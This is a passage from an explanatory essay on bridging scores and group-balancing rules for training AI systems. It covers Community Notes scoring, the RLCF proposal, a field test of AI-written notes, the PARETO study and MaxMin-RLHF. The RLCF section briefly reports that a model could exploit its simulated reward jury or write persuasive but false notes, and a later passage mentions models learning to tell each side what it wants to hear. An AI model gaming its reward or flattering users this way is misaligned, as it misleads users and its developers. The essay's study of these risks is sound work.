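- The note intercept i_n holds what remains, which is how much better people rate the note than their generosity and viewpoint would predict.

The note intercept is the bridging score. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term can explain the high ratings, so the intercept stays low. The intercept rises when both sides like the note, because no single slant can explain high ratings from raters at opposite ends of the scale.

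Community Notes infers viewpoints from the ratings alone. The algorithm starts with a mostly empty table of raters and notes, and finds the numbers for each rater and note that best reproduce the known ratings, a technique called matrix factorisation. If two sets of raters keep splitting over the same notes, giving them factors of opposite sign reproduces the pattern. On X, the resulting scale corresponds closely to politics, with left-leaning raters at the negative end. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, defend using a single scale by noting that one dimension explains over 83 per cent of the variation in votes in the US Congress.

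A small example shows how the bridging score differs from an average. Group A makes up 70 per cent of raters and has a factor of +1, while group B makes up 30 per cent and has a factor of −1. The terms for the general level and for generosity are zero, and the model fits the ratings exactly.

| Answer | Approval from A | Approval from B | Pooled mean | Slant f_n | Bridging score i_n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
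| P | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Q | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

For each answer, i_n + f_n must equal group A's average approval and i_n − f_n must equal group B's. Adding the two equations and halving the result gives the intercept, i_n, which is the midpoint between the groups' averages, whatever the groups' sizes. Ranking by the pooled mean puts P first, while bridging puts Q first. Answer R has as little slant as Q, but it scores lowest because both groups rate it as mediocre.

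The midpoint gives group B more influence than its size alone would, but no veto. If approval of P rose to 1.0 in group A and 0.35 in group B, P would score 0.675 and beat Q, although most of group B would still dislike it. A developer who wants to prevent this needs an explicit rule about groups. X's scoring software has optional settings for this, which require a minimum of net helpful ratings from the minority side.

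The result also depends on where zero is on the viewpoint scale, because a note's intercept is its predicted rating from someone whose factor is zero. Suppose A's factor is +0.6 and B's is −1.4, the same distance apart as before. P's intercept is then 0.69, equal to its pooled mean, and P wins again. Both versions fit the ratings perfectly, since changing the notes' intercepts can cancel any constant added to every rater's factor. The neutral position therefore depends on penalties in the fitting procedure, not on the ratings. A penalty on raters' factors would, by itself, put the average rater at zero and let the majority decide the result again. Anyone who uses the method should check that the fitted scores give the smaller group extra influence.

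### Penalties, thresholds and thinly rated notes

A typical rater scores fewer than 1 per cent of all notes, so many different sets of numbers would fit the ratings almost equally well. To choose among them, the algorithm minimises

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ_i·Σ (intercepts²) + λ_f·Σ (factors²)

The last two terms are regularisation penalties, which pull every intercept and factor towards zero. Community Notes penalises intercepts more heavily than factors, so when either slant or quality could explain why people like a note, the algorithm tends to attribute their ratings to slant.

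The penalty also explains why a note with few ratings scores low. Goyal and colleagues show that, if the other numbers stay fixed, the note's score is

i_n = (sum of adjusted ratings) / (number of ratings + λ)

where an adjusted rating is the original rating minus the parts that the model attributes to the general level, the rater's generosity and the match in viewpoint. Suppose a note's adjusted ratings average 0.5 and λ is 5, a value chosen for illustration. The note scores 0.25 after 5 ratings, 0.40 after 20 and 0.48 after 100, although people have liked it equally throughout.

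*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note needs a score of 0.4 before X shows it, and that X classifies a note scoring below −0.05 as not helpful. It adds that the live system has changed over time. X also requires at least five ratings, raises the score needed to 0.5 when a note attracts repeated complaints of the same kind, and sets a lower cut-off for rejecting notes with a strong slant. X is therefore likely to neither show nor reject a note that splits the raters.

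A low score can therefore mean that people dislike a note or that few have seen it, and a model trained on the raw scores would treat both cases the same. A developer could leave out notes with few ratings, or train on the individual ratings and let notes with more ratings carry more weight.

Few notes pass the threshold. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that 91 per cent of posts with a proposed note never received one that reached helpful status. They also cite an average delay of 15 hours before a note appears, by which time a post has typically reached 80 per cent of its audience. The delay is a serious problem for fact-checking but a minor one for training, since a developer can wait for the ratings. Uneven coverage is a bigger problem for training, because accurate notes are less likely to reach helpful status when the subject is polarising. One report found that 74 per cent of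 accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. A model trained on successful notes would therefore have the fewest examples on the subjects where bridging could help most.

Goyal and colleagues try to reduce the number of ratings a note needs. The standard formula counts every adjusted rating equally, including those from people who click carelessly. Their version replaces i_n with ρ_u·i_n, where ρ_u is higher, and gives a rater more influence, when the rater's adjusted ratings closely follow the quality estimates derived from everyone's ratings. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 election, this version needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy on heavily rated notes. Nobody has an outside measure of these notes' quality, so the comparison relies on the ratings' consistency with one another. A rater who spots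 an error that most people miss could lose influence because her ratings would look like noise.

### What remains in the score

Bridging removes from the score influences that divide raters, but keeps those they share. If every rater gives an extra 0.05 to an answer that opens with a compliment, a flattering version of Q gets 0.70 from both groups and a bridging score of 0.70, so the compliment counts as quality. Bridging should work better against an assistant that endorses its user's politics, because raters on the other side won't enjoy the endorsement, but this requires people other than the user to rate the answer.

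The score doesn't directly measure accuracy either. A true statement that one camp rejects gets a large slant and a low intercept, while a mistake that both camps share can score well. Mohammadi and colleagues report that contributors' verdicts often closely match those of professional fact-checkers. This is most reassuring where facts can be checked and sources are plentiful, as is usually the case for a note about a single claim.

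Bridging also depends on raters stating their own opinions, and Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that X has given them a reason not to. In September 2022, the programme began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched each note's eventual status, and contributors need a good enough record to write notes. Someone with minority views can protect that record by predicting the outcome instead of judging the note. The researchers compared the months before and after 1 October 2022 and found that the share of raters on the majority side rose from 58 to 63 per cent, while those on the minority side moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

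Elon Musk bought Twitter in the same October, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the new rule. But the researchers found that established raters shifted more than newcomers, which fits their explanation. If they are right, the rule creates some of the agreement that the algorithm then treats as evidence of quality, and a model trained on the scores would learn the majority's taste as if it were consensus. A developer who recruits raters for bridging should therefore avoid rewarding them for matching the final result.

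### Training on a predicted bridging score

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, including three members of X's Community Notes staff, propose using bridging as a reward signal. People and language models would both write notes, but only people would rate them, and the ratings would be used to improve the models. The training method, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), would work in four steps.

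1. The developer trains a reward model on past notes and ratings to predict how various types of user would rate a new note.
2. The language model drafts a note, and the reward model predicts each type's rating of it.
3. The system combines the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept, i_n.
4. The developer uses that number as the reward.

Li and colleagues considered predicting the bridging score in one step, but prefer to predict the individual ratings first. If the predicted ratings are 0.9 from one group and 0.2 from another, the developer can see who objects, which a single prediction of 0.55 wouldn't show. The developer can also switch to another rule for combining groups without collecting new ratings.

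The idea builds on Supernotes, an earlier system by De, Bakker, Baxter and Saveski, who also worked on the RLCF proposal. When a post has attracted several competing notes, a language model combines them into many candidate versions of a single note. A scoring model trained on past ratings then predicts how raters with different viewpoints would respond to each candidate, and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted helpfulness.

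Supernotes is a form of best-of-n selection. RLCF would use a similar jury of simulated raters during training, so the model being trained could learn to exploit the jury's mistakes. For example, if the raters overvalued links, the model could learn to add more and more of them.

Community Notes has a safeguard against this, because real people still rate every note before the public sees it. If the simulated jury gave high scores to a batch of notes that the real raters rejected, the developer would find out within days and could retrain the reward model. The safeguard depends on raters noticing what is wrong, and Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write persuasive but false notes. They also expect that a model trained only to maximise the predicted score would end up writing in a bland, inoffensive style. Their paper is a proposal and research agenda, and it reports no training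 run.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) have since used the name RLCF for a different method, training on citations, in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They assembled 720,341 pairs of scientific papers, matched by field and year, and trained a model to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Their 30-billion-parameter version chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time. They then trained a second model to propose research ideas that the first one preferred.

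Citations measure popularity. Matching papers by field and year removes two unfair advantages, but the method doesn't check whether the citations come from researchers who usually disagree. A paper with 500 citations from one school of thought would beat a paper with 300 spread across rival schools. The work by Tong and colleagues supports the general idea that a model can learn to predict a community's response and that another model can train on those predictions, but it provides no evidence about bridging.

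### A field test of AI-written notes

X now lets outside developers submit AI-written notes, which it labels as AI-written and puts through the same rating process as human notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, used this feature to test their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared the 1,614 notes it published on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

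The note writer was a series of prompted steps using existing models. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to look for sources across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note. It declined about 29 per cent of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 7 per cent for lack of evidence. When it decided a note was needed, it wrote one, and automatic checks tested the note's links and length and whether its wording was too opinionated.

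The AI notes received better ratings on average from all three groups of raters.

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | AI notes rated unhelpful | Human notes rated unhelpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

The gain in helpful ratings was about half as large on the right as on the left. In a statistical model that allows for differences between individual notes and raters, the advantage of AI notes on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. A version that treats viewpoint as continuous implies that raters well to the right slightly preferred the human notes. The group averages therefore support the summary "higher ratings across the spectrum", but it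 is optimistic about raters on the right.

The table also shows that approval and balance are different goals. Left- and right-leaning raters differed by less than a point on human notes, but by more than six points on AI notes. The midpoint between the two sides is still higher for AI notes, at about 76 per cent against 68, so the simple version of bridging would favour AI notes, but someone who cared most about treating both sides alike might prefer the human ones.

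AI notes were rated better than human notes, but a smaller share of them reached the public (13.1 per cent compared with 18.0 per cent). Timing accounts for at least part of this. An AI writer can't see a post until enough users have flagged it, whereas a person can write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and human notes 51, and the penalty in the scoring formula holds back notes with fewer ratings.

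Li and Bakker tried several ways to make the comparison fairer. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9 per cent of AI notes and 27.0 per cent of human notes were published, a difference that chance could easily produce. This check has a weakness, since notes that attract many ratings may differ from those that don't. When they compared only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the rates were again close, at 21.6 per cent for AI notes and 22.8 per cent for human notes.

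They also recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. But people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71 per cent of the time, preferring the AI note 16 per cent of the time and the human one 13 per cent. In another comparison, which used X's own scores and counted each post equally, the AI note came out ahead only 46 per cent of the time. Together, these checks suggest that raters found the AI notes about as good as the human ones, and perhaps slightly better.

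Raters can give reasons for their ratings. They cited good sources more often for AI notes than for human notes (58 per cent against 51) and called AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15 per cent against 22). They were about equally likely to call either kind incorrect, so the AI writer's advantage came more from sourcing and tone than from perceived accuracy. Raters also said more often that an AI note wasn't needed (37 per cent against 26), often because the AI had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim.

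The test doesn't show that RLCF works, because no model learned from the ratings. Li and Bakker improved their writer by reading its output and changing its instructions. The results do show that careful prompting can already win approval from different sides, so a writer trained with RLCF would have to do better than a carefully prompted one. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on the predicted bridging score and the other on the predicted average rating, and have both submit notes at the same time. Real raters could then judge whether bridging had broadened the notes' appeal, and fact-checkers could check whether accuracy had suffered.

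Such a test may become harder to interpret as AI notes multiply. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report in *Indicator*, according to whose headline eight bots write half of X's notes. A reward model trained on recent ratings would increasingly learn how people respond to notes from a few AI writers, and future writers could imitate those few.

### From public notes to private answers

A community note deals with one post, usually makes one factual point, and is a few dozen words long. Many people see the same note, and many of them have long records of rating other notes. An assistant's answer may run to several pages on a subject only one person asked about, and often nobody else reads it. A developer would have to artificially recreate most of the conditions that Community Notes has because it is public.

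#### Shared items

Bridging requires people with different outlooks to rate the same answer. A single thumbs-up can't separate the answer's quality from its slant, because the model would have to estimate both from one rating. The developer would therefore need a panel to rate a common set of prompts and answers.

The panel has to be fairly large. If ratings of answers P and Q have a standard deviation of 0.4 within each group, then with ten raters per answer, seven from group A and three from group B, Q would score higher than P only about 70 per cent of the time. With a hundred raters per answer, that would rise to about 95 per cent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of raters in group B, so recruiting equal numbers from each group would help. At a minute per rating and $50 an hour, a hundred ratings for each of 10,000 answers would cost about $830,000. A reward model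 could then predict the panel's ratings of other answers.

#### Repeat raters

Community Notes estimates a rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and treats new raters as neutral until they have rated enough notes. Most users of an assistant rate few answers, nearly all from their own conversations. The algorithm can't use ratings to compare the viewpoints of two people who have never rated the same thing.

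A standing panel solves this problem because its members can rate hundreds of shared answers. The developer could also ask people about their outlook, which is quicker but requires deciding in advance which divisions matter. Inferring outlooks from ordinary users' activity would mean keeping a profile of each user's probable politics, and many people would object to that even if it improved the assistant.

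The scale may also measure something other than politics. Matrix factorisation finds whichever division explains most of the variation in ratings. On X that division is political, but among raters of an assistant it could be between those who like long answers and those who like short ones. "People who usually disagree" would then mean people who disagree about length. If the model had only one scale, it would no longer filter out political slant, and an answer that pleased a political majority could get a high intercept. Adding scales might help, but Goyal and colleagues warn that the extra ones may mostly fit noise when each person rates so few items. Fitting a separate model for each subject, as X does for some topics, might work better if every subject had enough ratings.

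#### Private conversations

A panel, like OpenAI's paid reviewers, would have to read real conversations to rate them. Users could volunteer their conversations, but those who do may not be typical. The developer could write imitations instead, but these leave out much of what makes advice good or bad for a particular person.

Private answers also lack a safeguard that community notes have: real people rate every note before it appears. If the simulated jury is wrong about an assistant's answer, the user receives it anyway. After each round of training, the developer could have a panel of people rate a sample of answers and compare their ratings with the predictions, but this would catch only the errors in the sample, usually after other users had seen similar ones.

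Some requests also call for an answer that one side will dislike. Suppose a student asks for a speech in favour of rent control. A forceful speech might get 0.9 from supporters and 0.3 from opponents, for a bridging score of 0.6. A half-hearted speech that gets 0.65 from both groups would beat it, even though the student wanted the forceful one. Asking raters whether the speech does what the student requested, instead of whether they find it helpful, should reduce the gap between the groups, because an opponent of rent control can still recognise a good argument for it.

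Agreement among strangers should probably count for less in personal matters, such as the woman's dispute with her sister over the loan, because people from across the political spectrum may agree on an answer that ignores what she values most. Bridging suits questions that divide the public and that an assistant answers in much the same way for millions of people, such as how to describe a disputed election or summarise the arguments over immigration. People who didn't ask those questions also have a stake in the answers.

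## Rules for balancing approval between groups

Bridging infers people's viewpoints from patterns in their ratings. An answer can earn a high bridging score even if most of one group dislikes it, as long as the other group likes it enough. A developer who wants more control can ask raters where they stand on an issue, average each side's approval separately, and state a rule for combining the averages. The rule sets how much one side's approval counts relative to the other's, and the same ratings can lead to different answers under different rules.

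### Maximum equal approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called maximum equal approval for questions that divide the public over values, such as whether abortion should be legal. Let s₁ and s₂ be two opposing groups' average approval of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule has two steps.

1. Discard any answer if one group likes some other answer more and the second group likes that other answer at least as much. The answers that survive form the Pareto frontier, on which one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls.
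2. From the frontier, choose the answer with the least imbalance, for instance the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|.

The first step is necessary because an answer that both groups hate is perfectly balanced.

Besides the gap between the two scores, imbalance could also be measured by their ratio or by the lower score. If small changes of wording can shift approval smoothly from one group to the other, the frontier crosses the line of equal approval at exactly one point, which is the best choice by all three measures. With only a few drafts, the best choice can depend on the measure. Suppose the two groups give one draft 0.9 and 0.5, and another 0.45 and 0.6. The second draft has the smaller gap, but its lower score is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the first.

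Training needs a number for each answer, and the minimum is the easiest of the three to use because a developer can calculate it from that answer's ratings alone. Finding the frontier requires comparing the answer with every alternative. A reward that only penalised the gap would favour answers that everyone dislikes equally.

Stray and colleagues argue that any answer to a contested question will influence people. An assistant that never changed anyone's mind would have to withhold the facts most likely to do so. They conclude from research on mediation that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust in a shared source. They accept that some assistants may take sides, but think the public also needs some that nearly everyone trusts.

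### Four answers under different rules

In the earlier example, 70 per cent of raters were in group A and 30 per cent were in group B. Adding a fourth answer, S, shows how the rules differ. Everyone in group A and 40 per cent of group B approve of S.

| Answer | Approval from A | Approval from B | Pooled mean | Midpoint of the groups | Lower of the two | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
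| P | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| S | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

S has the highest pooled mean and the highest midpoint, which is the simplified bridging score. The worst-off-group rule, or maximin, ranks answers by the lower of the two groups' approvals and picks Q. Maximum equal approval also picks Q. It discards P, which both groups like less than S, and R, which both like less than Q. It then picks Q over S because Q has the smaller gap between the two groups' approvals.

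Intermediate rules are possible too. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a standard family of formulas from welfare economics:

W = [average of u^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here u is each person's approval and α sets how much inequality counts against an answer. The formula gives the ordinary average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the lowest approval as α grows. If the formula treats groups A and B as two people, S scores higher than Q when α is below about 0.74, and Q scores higher above that.

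Choosing Q over S raises group B's approval by 0.25 and lowers group A's by 0.35, although A is more than twice as large. That would be a poor choice for a recipe or a piece of code, but it is easier to defend for a description of the abortion debate, where people on the losing side might stop using the assistant or stop believing it.

### The PARETO study

The rule would be of little use if no answer to a divisive question could please both sides. To test whether such answers exist, Stray and colleagues ran a study called PARETO on 20 American issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They divided people into two sides on each issue with a question adapted from established surveys. They took ten prompts per issue, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted in either direction. In one prompt, a user asked whether immigration officers could arrest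 a Spanish-speaking neighbour who had slammed his door in the user's face.

Each prompt got eight answers, for a total of 1,600. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each wrote one with minimal instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which were an argument for each side and a balanced answer that merged the two. The balanced answer was up to 150 words long, with a paragraph of equal length for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs.

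The researchers recruited 7,434 people, who each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each without knowing which model had written it. The main measure was agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, converted to a number from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 therefore means "agree", not that 75 per cent of people approved.

| Answer | Average from conservative side | Average from liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
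| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Each side rated the balanced answer only about 0.06 lower than an answer that argued for that side, which is a quarter of a step on the five-point scale. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent for liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the issue had no second side.

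Four of the five default answers leaned liberal on average, GPT's most of all. Grok's default was almost even, but both sides usually approved of other answers more, so it resembles answer R in the example. Its average also hid differences between issues, since it leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation. Answers to slanted or emotional prompts scored lower than answers to neutral ones, especially among the defaults, so a test that used only neutral survey questions would overstate how well the models do.

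Participants' views on trade unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the main liberal–conservative division, and most participants took both liberal and conservative positions across their four issues. Asking about each issue therefore avoids an error that a single viewpoint scale, like the one Community Notes uses, could make by putting someone on the wrong side of a particular dispute.

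#### What the rating questions measured

Participants also said whether the answer was fair, summarised the issue well, included their view, or was biased against their view. They were asked, too, whether they trusted the AI and would use it again. Responses to all seven statements correlated positively, and the pattern of results was similar whichever statement the researchers used. The correlation was weakest for the statement about bias, perhaps because it was the only one worded negatively. Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure much the same thing, as earlier research on the credibility of news had found.

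The wording still made some difference, because balance lowered ratings less when the question was about fairness. Moving from a favourable one-sided answer to a balanced one lowered approval by up to 10 per cent on average, but lowered agreement that the answer was fair by no more than 2 per cent. People therefore judged an answer that took their side about as fair as a balanced one. A developer who asked only one side would learn little about fairness, whatever the wording of the question.

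#### How far the results go

PARETO evaluates finished answers and does not train a model. Its definition requires finding the best answer to each prompt, but each answer received only about 19 ratings, so the researchers pooled the ten prompts on each issue and compared kinds of answer instead. If ratings on each side have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average for an issue is uncertain by about 0.03. That is enough to change which of two kinds of answer with similar ratings ranks higher on an issue, though the overall advantage of the balanced answers is much more certain.

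The raters were also judging answers to other people's questions. Someone who had posted an angry question about vouchers might be less pleased with a balanced reply than a rater who held the same opinion. A fixed sequence of prompts produced the balanced answers, so a developer who trained a model on this signal would need to show that the model did better than the prompts.

### Consensus statements

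In 2022, Bakker and colleagues built a system that writes statements for people who disagree. They asked small groups of people in Britain to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters used each group's opinions to draft 16 statements that the whole group might accept. A reward model then predicted from each member's opinion how much that member would agree with each draft, and a welfare formula combined the predictions to choose a statement. More than 70 per cent of the time, participants preferred the chosen statements to those of a model that had only received instructions.

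When the researchers generated statements without using some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so the model wasn't just producing bland text that would suit any group. But changing the welfare formula from the average to the worst-off member made no reliable difference to average or minimum agreement. In PARETO, measuring imbalance by gap, ratio or minimum also hardly changed which answers won. This is probably because both sets of candidates included statements written to be acceptable to everyone. The choice between rules matters when the best-liked candidates resemble S and Q.

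Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this into the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 participants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay from Columbia University's Knight Institute, describes the machine's central step as a simulated election, in which the reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts and a ranked voting method picks the winner. Members then criticise the winning draft, the machine revises it, and they vote again.

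Rankings avoid the assumption that one person's 6 out of 7 means the same as another's. They also limit what anyone can gain by exaggerating. But they discard information about intensity, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to human mediators' 56 per cent of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The summary also reports that the machine was better at presenting the majority's position but no better at including the minority's. According to the Knight Institute essay, the first statements weighted each side in proportion to its numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. Written criticism therefore changed the balance even though the voting rule stayed the same.

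In these systems, the people whose approval counts have explained their views and can reject the statement. An assistant usually lacks this advantage. When it answers a question about immigration, for example, it has to rely on predictions about people who are not in the conversation.

### The voting rule inside ordinary training

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's pooled choices is also using a rule for combining preferences, usually without having chosen it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers as a Borda count would, provided raters compare every pair equally often. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

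Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 0.60. Y beats X 40 per cent of the time and Z every time, so its average is 0.70 and it wins. If the developer had left out Z, which nobody ranks first, X would have beaten Y by 60 to 40. Pooled training therefore doesn't always favour the answer that most raters rank first, and the result can depend on which other answers are in the comparisons.

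Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to fitting a single reward. It selects an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no other would beat more than half the time. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects this approach with a voting rule that Peter Fishburn described in 1984. In the example, Nash learning always chooses X, so the minority has even less influence than under the Borda count.

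*Differential Voting* (2026) argues that developers should choose the voting rule deliberately, because changing the training loss changes the rule. No choice will satisfy everyone. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the classical proofs that no voting system meets every reasonable requirement don't apply exactly to language models but remain a useful warning. Much of this work is recent and theoretical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the proposed links between voting theory and training appear only in preprints and are not settled practice.

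### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-off-group rule during training. They prove that a single reward model fitted to pooled choices must misrepresent a group with distinctive preferences, and that the minimum error grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. When GPT-4 simulated two groups of equal size, one pooled reward model predicted the groups' choices correctly 67 and 70 per cent of the time. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing at random.

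Their method needs no group labels, only records of which choices came from the same person. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best explains that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each round of training then finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward. *MPO* (2025) points out that this amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make that sum as small as possible.

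In one test, the model trained with the worst-off method beat the starting model 57.5 per cent of the time by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's. Models trained on a pooled reward scored 55 and 45 per cent when the data had ten users from the first group for each one from the second, and 56 and 52 per cent when the groups were equal. The second comparison is fairer, because the worst-off method also learned its rewards from evenly divided users. Two other pairs of groups showed smaller gains of about one to three points. The tests used only 50 instructions, so chance could explain differences of that size.

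In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted positive sentiment and 20 per cent wanted brevity. These preferences were easier to reconcile than political ones, because a review can be both short and positive. The result doesn't show what happens when pleasing one group necessarily displeases the other.

The method also has to compare rewards between groups. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to all of group B's scores would leave the predictions unchanged, but B would then almost never count as worst off. Pairwise choices alone therefore don't show which group is less satisfied. A developer could set a common zero, for instance by giving the starting model's answers a score of zero for every group, or ask for ratings on a labelled scale, as PARETO did. Those ratings are still comparable only if "agree"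 means roughly the same to both groups.

### Disagreement without named groups

Some reward models represent how divided people are, without recording who disagrees with whom. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a language model choose between the same two answers ten times, as a stand-in for ten people. They turned the result into a margin, which is 1 if all ten choices agree, 0.4 for a seven-to-three split and 0 for an even split. During training, the reward model has to score the preferred answer higher by about this margin or more, so it learns large gaps only for clear preferences.

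The test used 150 pairs, for which three annotators estimated how many people in ten would choose each answer. The correlation between the reward model and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on questions with one right answer. The gain is modest, and both the simulated votes and the annotators' estimates are guesses about what a wider population would prefer.

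Measuring disagreement this way can also hide a division between groups. If each rating is a yes or no, 82 per cent of raters approve of S and 65 per cent approve of Q, so ratings of S look more unanimous. But everyone who objects to S belongs to group B, while members of the two groups are equally likely to object to Q. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which follows the majority, doesn't settle how to represent minorities fairly.

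### A separate answer for each group

Personalised rewards avoid the need for a compromise. In the four-answer example, group A could receive S and group B could receive Q. Average approval would then be about 0.90, higher than for any single answer.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, show how to adapt a reward model to each user without asking users about themselves. Their system turns a few of a user's past choices into a compact description of that user's preferences, which the reward model uses to score answers. If some users want detail and others want brevity, a pooled reward model may rate long and short answers equally, while theirs learns which each user prefers. They report that their reward models outperformed earlier methods by 10 to 25 per cent on language tasks with conflicting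 preferences.

This approach is clearly better for length, tone and reading level. On political questions, however, it would reward an assistant for telling each side what it wants to hear, and Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users showed that a model can learn to do this. In PARETO, moving from a balanced answer to one that takes the user's side raised approval by only about 0.06 on average, so a developer who refuses to personalise political opinions would usually lose little approval.

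The Community Alignment dataset supports both kinds of work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that standard ways of collecting preferences can't teach a model certain preferences, and introduced the dataset to fill this gap. The problem affects every rule for choosing between drafts, because a rule can't select an answer like Q if the model never writes one. The paper describes the ability to represent many preferences as a step towards serving a diverse public, but cautions that developers shouldn't necessarily steer a model to any preference a user has. Stray and colleagues could not use the dataset for their own study because it contains no political prompts.

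### Deciding which groups count

Dividing the groups differently can change the result, even if the ratings stay the same. Suppose group B consists of B1, with two-thirds of its members, and B2, with the rest. B1 gives Q an approval of 0.90 and B2 gives it 0.15, so B's average is still 0.65. Both subgroups give R 0.50. If the developer counts A, B1 and B2 separately, the worst-off-group rule now chooses R, the mediocre answer, because Q's lowest score is 0.15. Maximum equal approval also chooses R, which is back on the frontier because B2 prefers it to Q.

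Stray and colleagues chose their issues and sides by hand, which is workable for 20 familiar disputes but not for every question an assistant might receive. They suggest finding the sides from survey data with a method that allows a fixed number of positions. If the number is four, the method guarantees proportional representation to every like-minded group with at least a quarter of the population. This guarantee depends on how many people hold a position, regardless of how good the arguments for it are. A group with 10 per cent of the population would have no such guarantee unless the developer allowed ten positions, and a 150-word answer could hardly cover that many adequately.

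Averages are also unreliable for small groups. A group that makes up 1 per cent of a thousand raters has about ten members, so a rule based on the lowest group average will often respond to whichever small group happened to give harsh ratings. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method that limits how far the average benefit to a group can fall short of the best achievable. This guarantee covers every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest, so the method needs ten times as much data if the smallest group is 1 per cent of the population as it does if that group is 10 per cent. In tests on human ratings of coffee and ratings generated by language models, the method improved results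 for every group.

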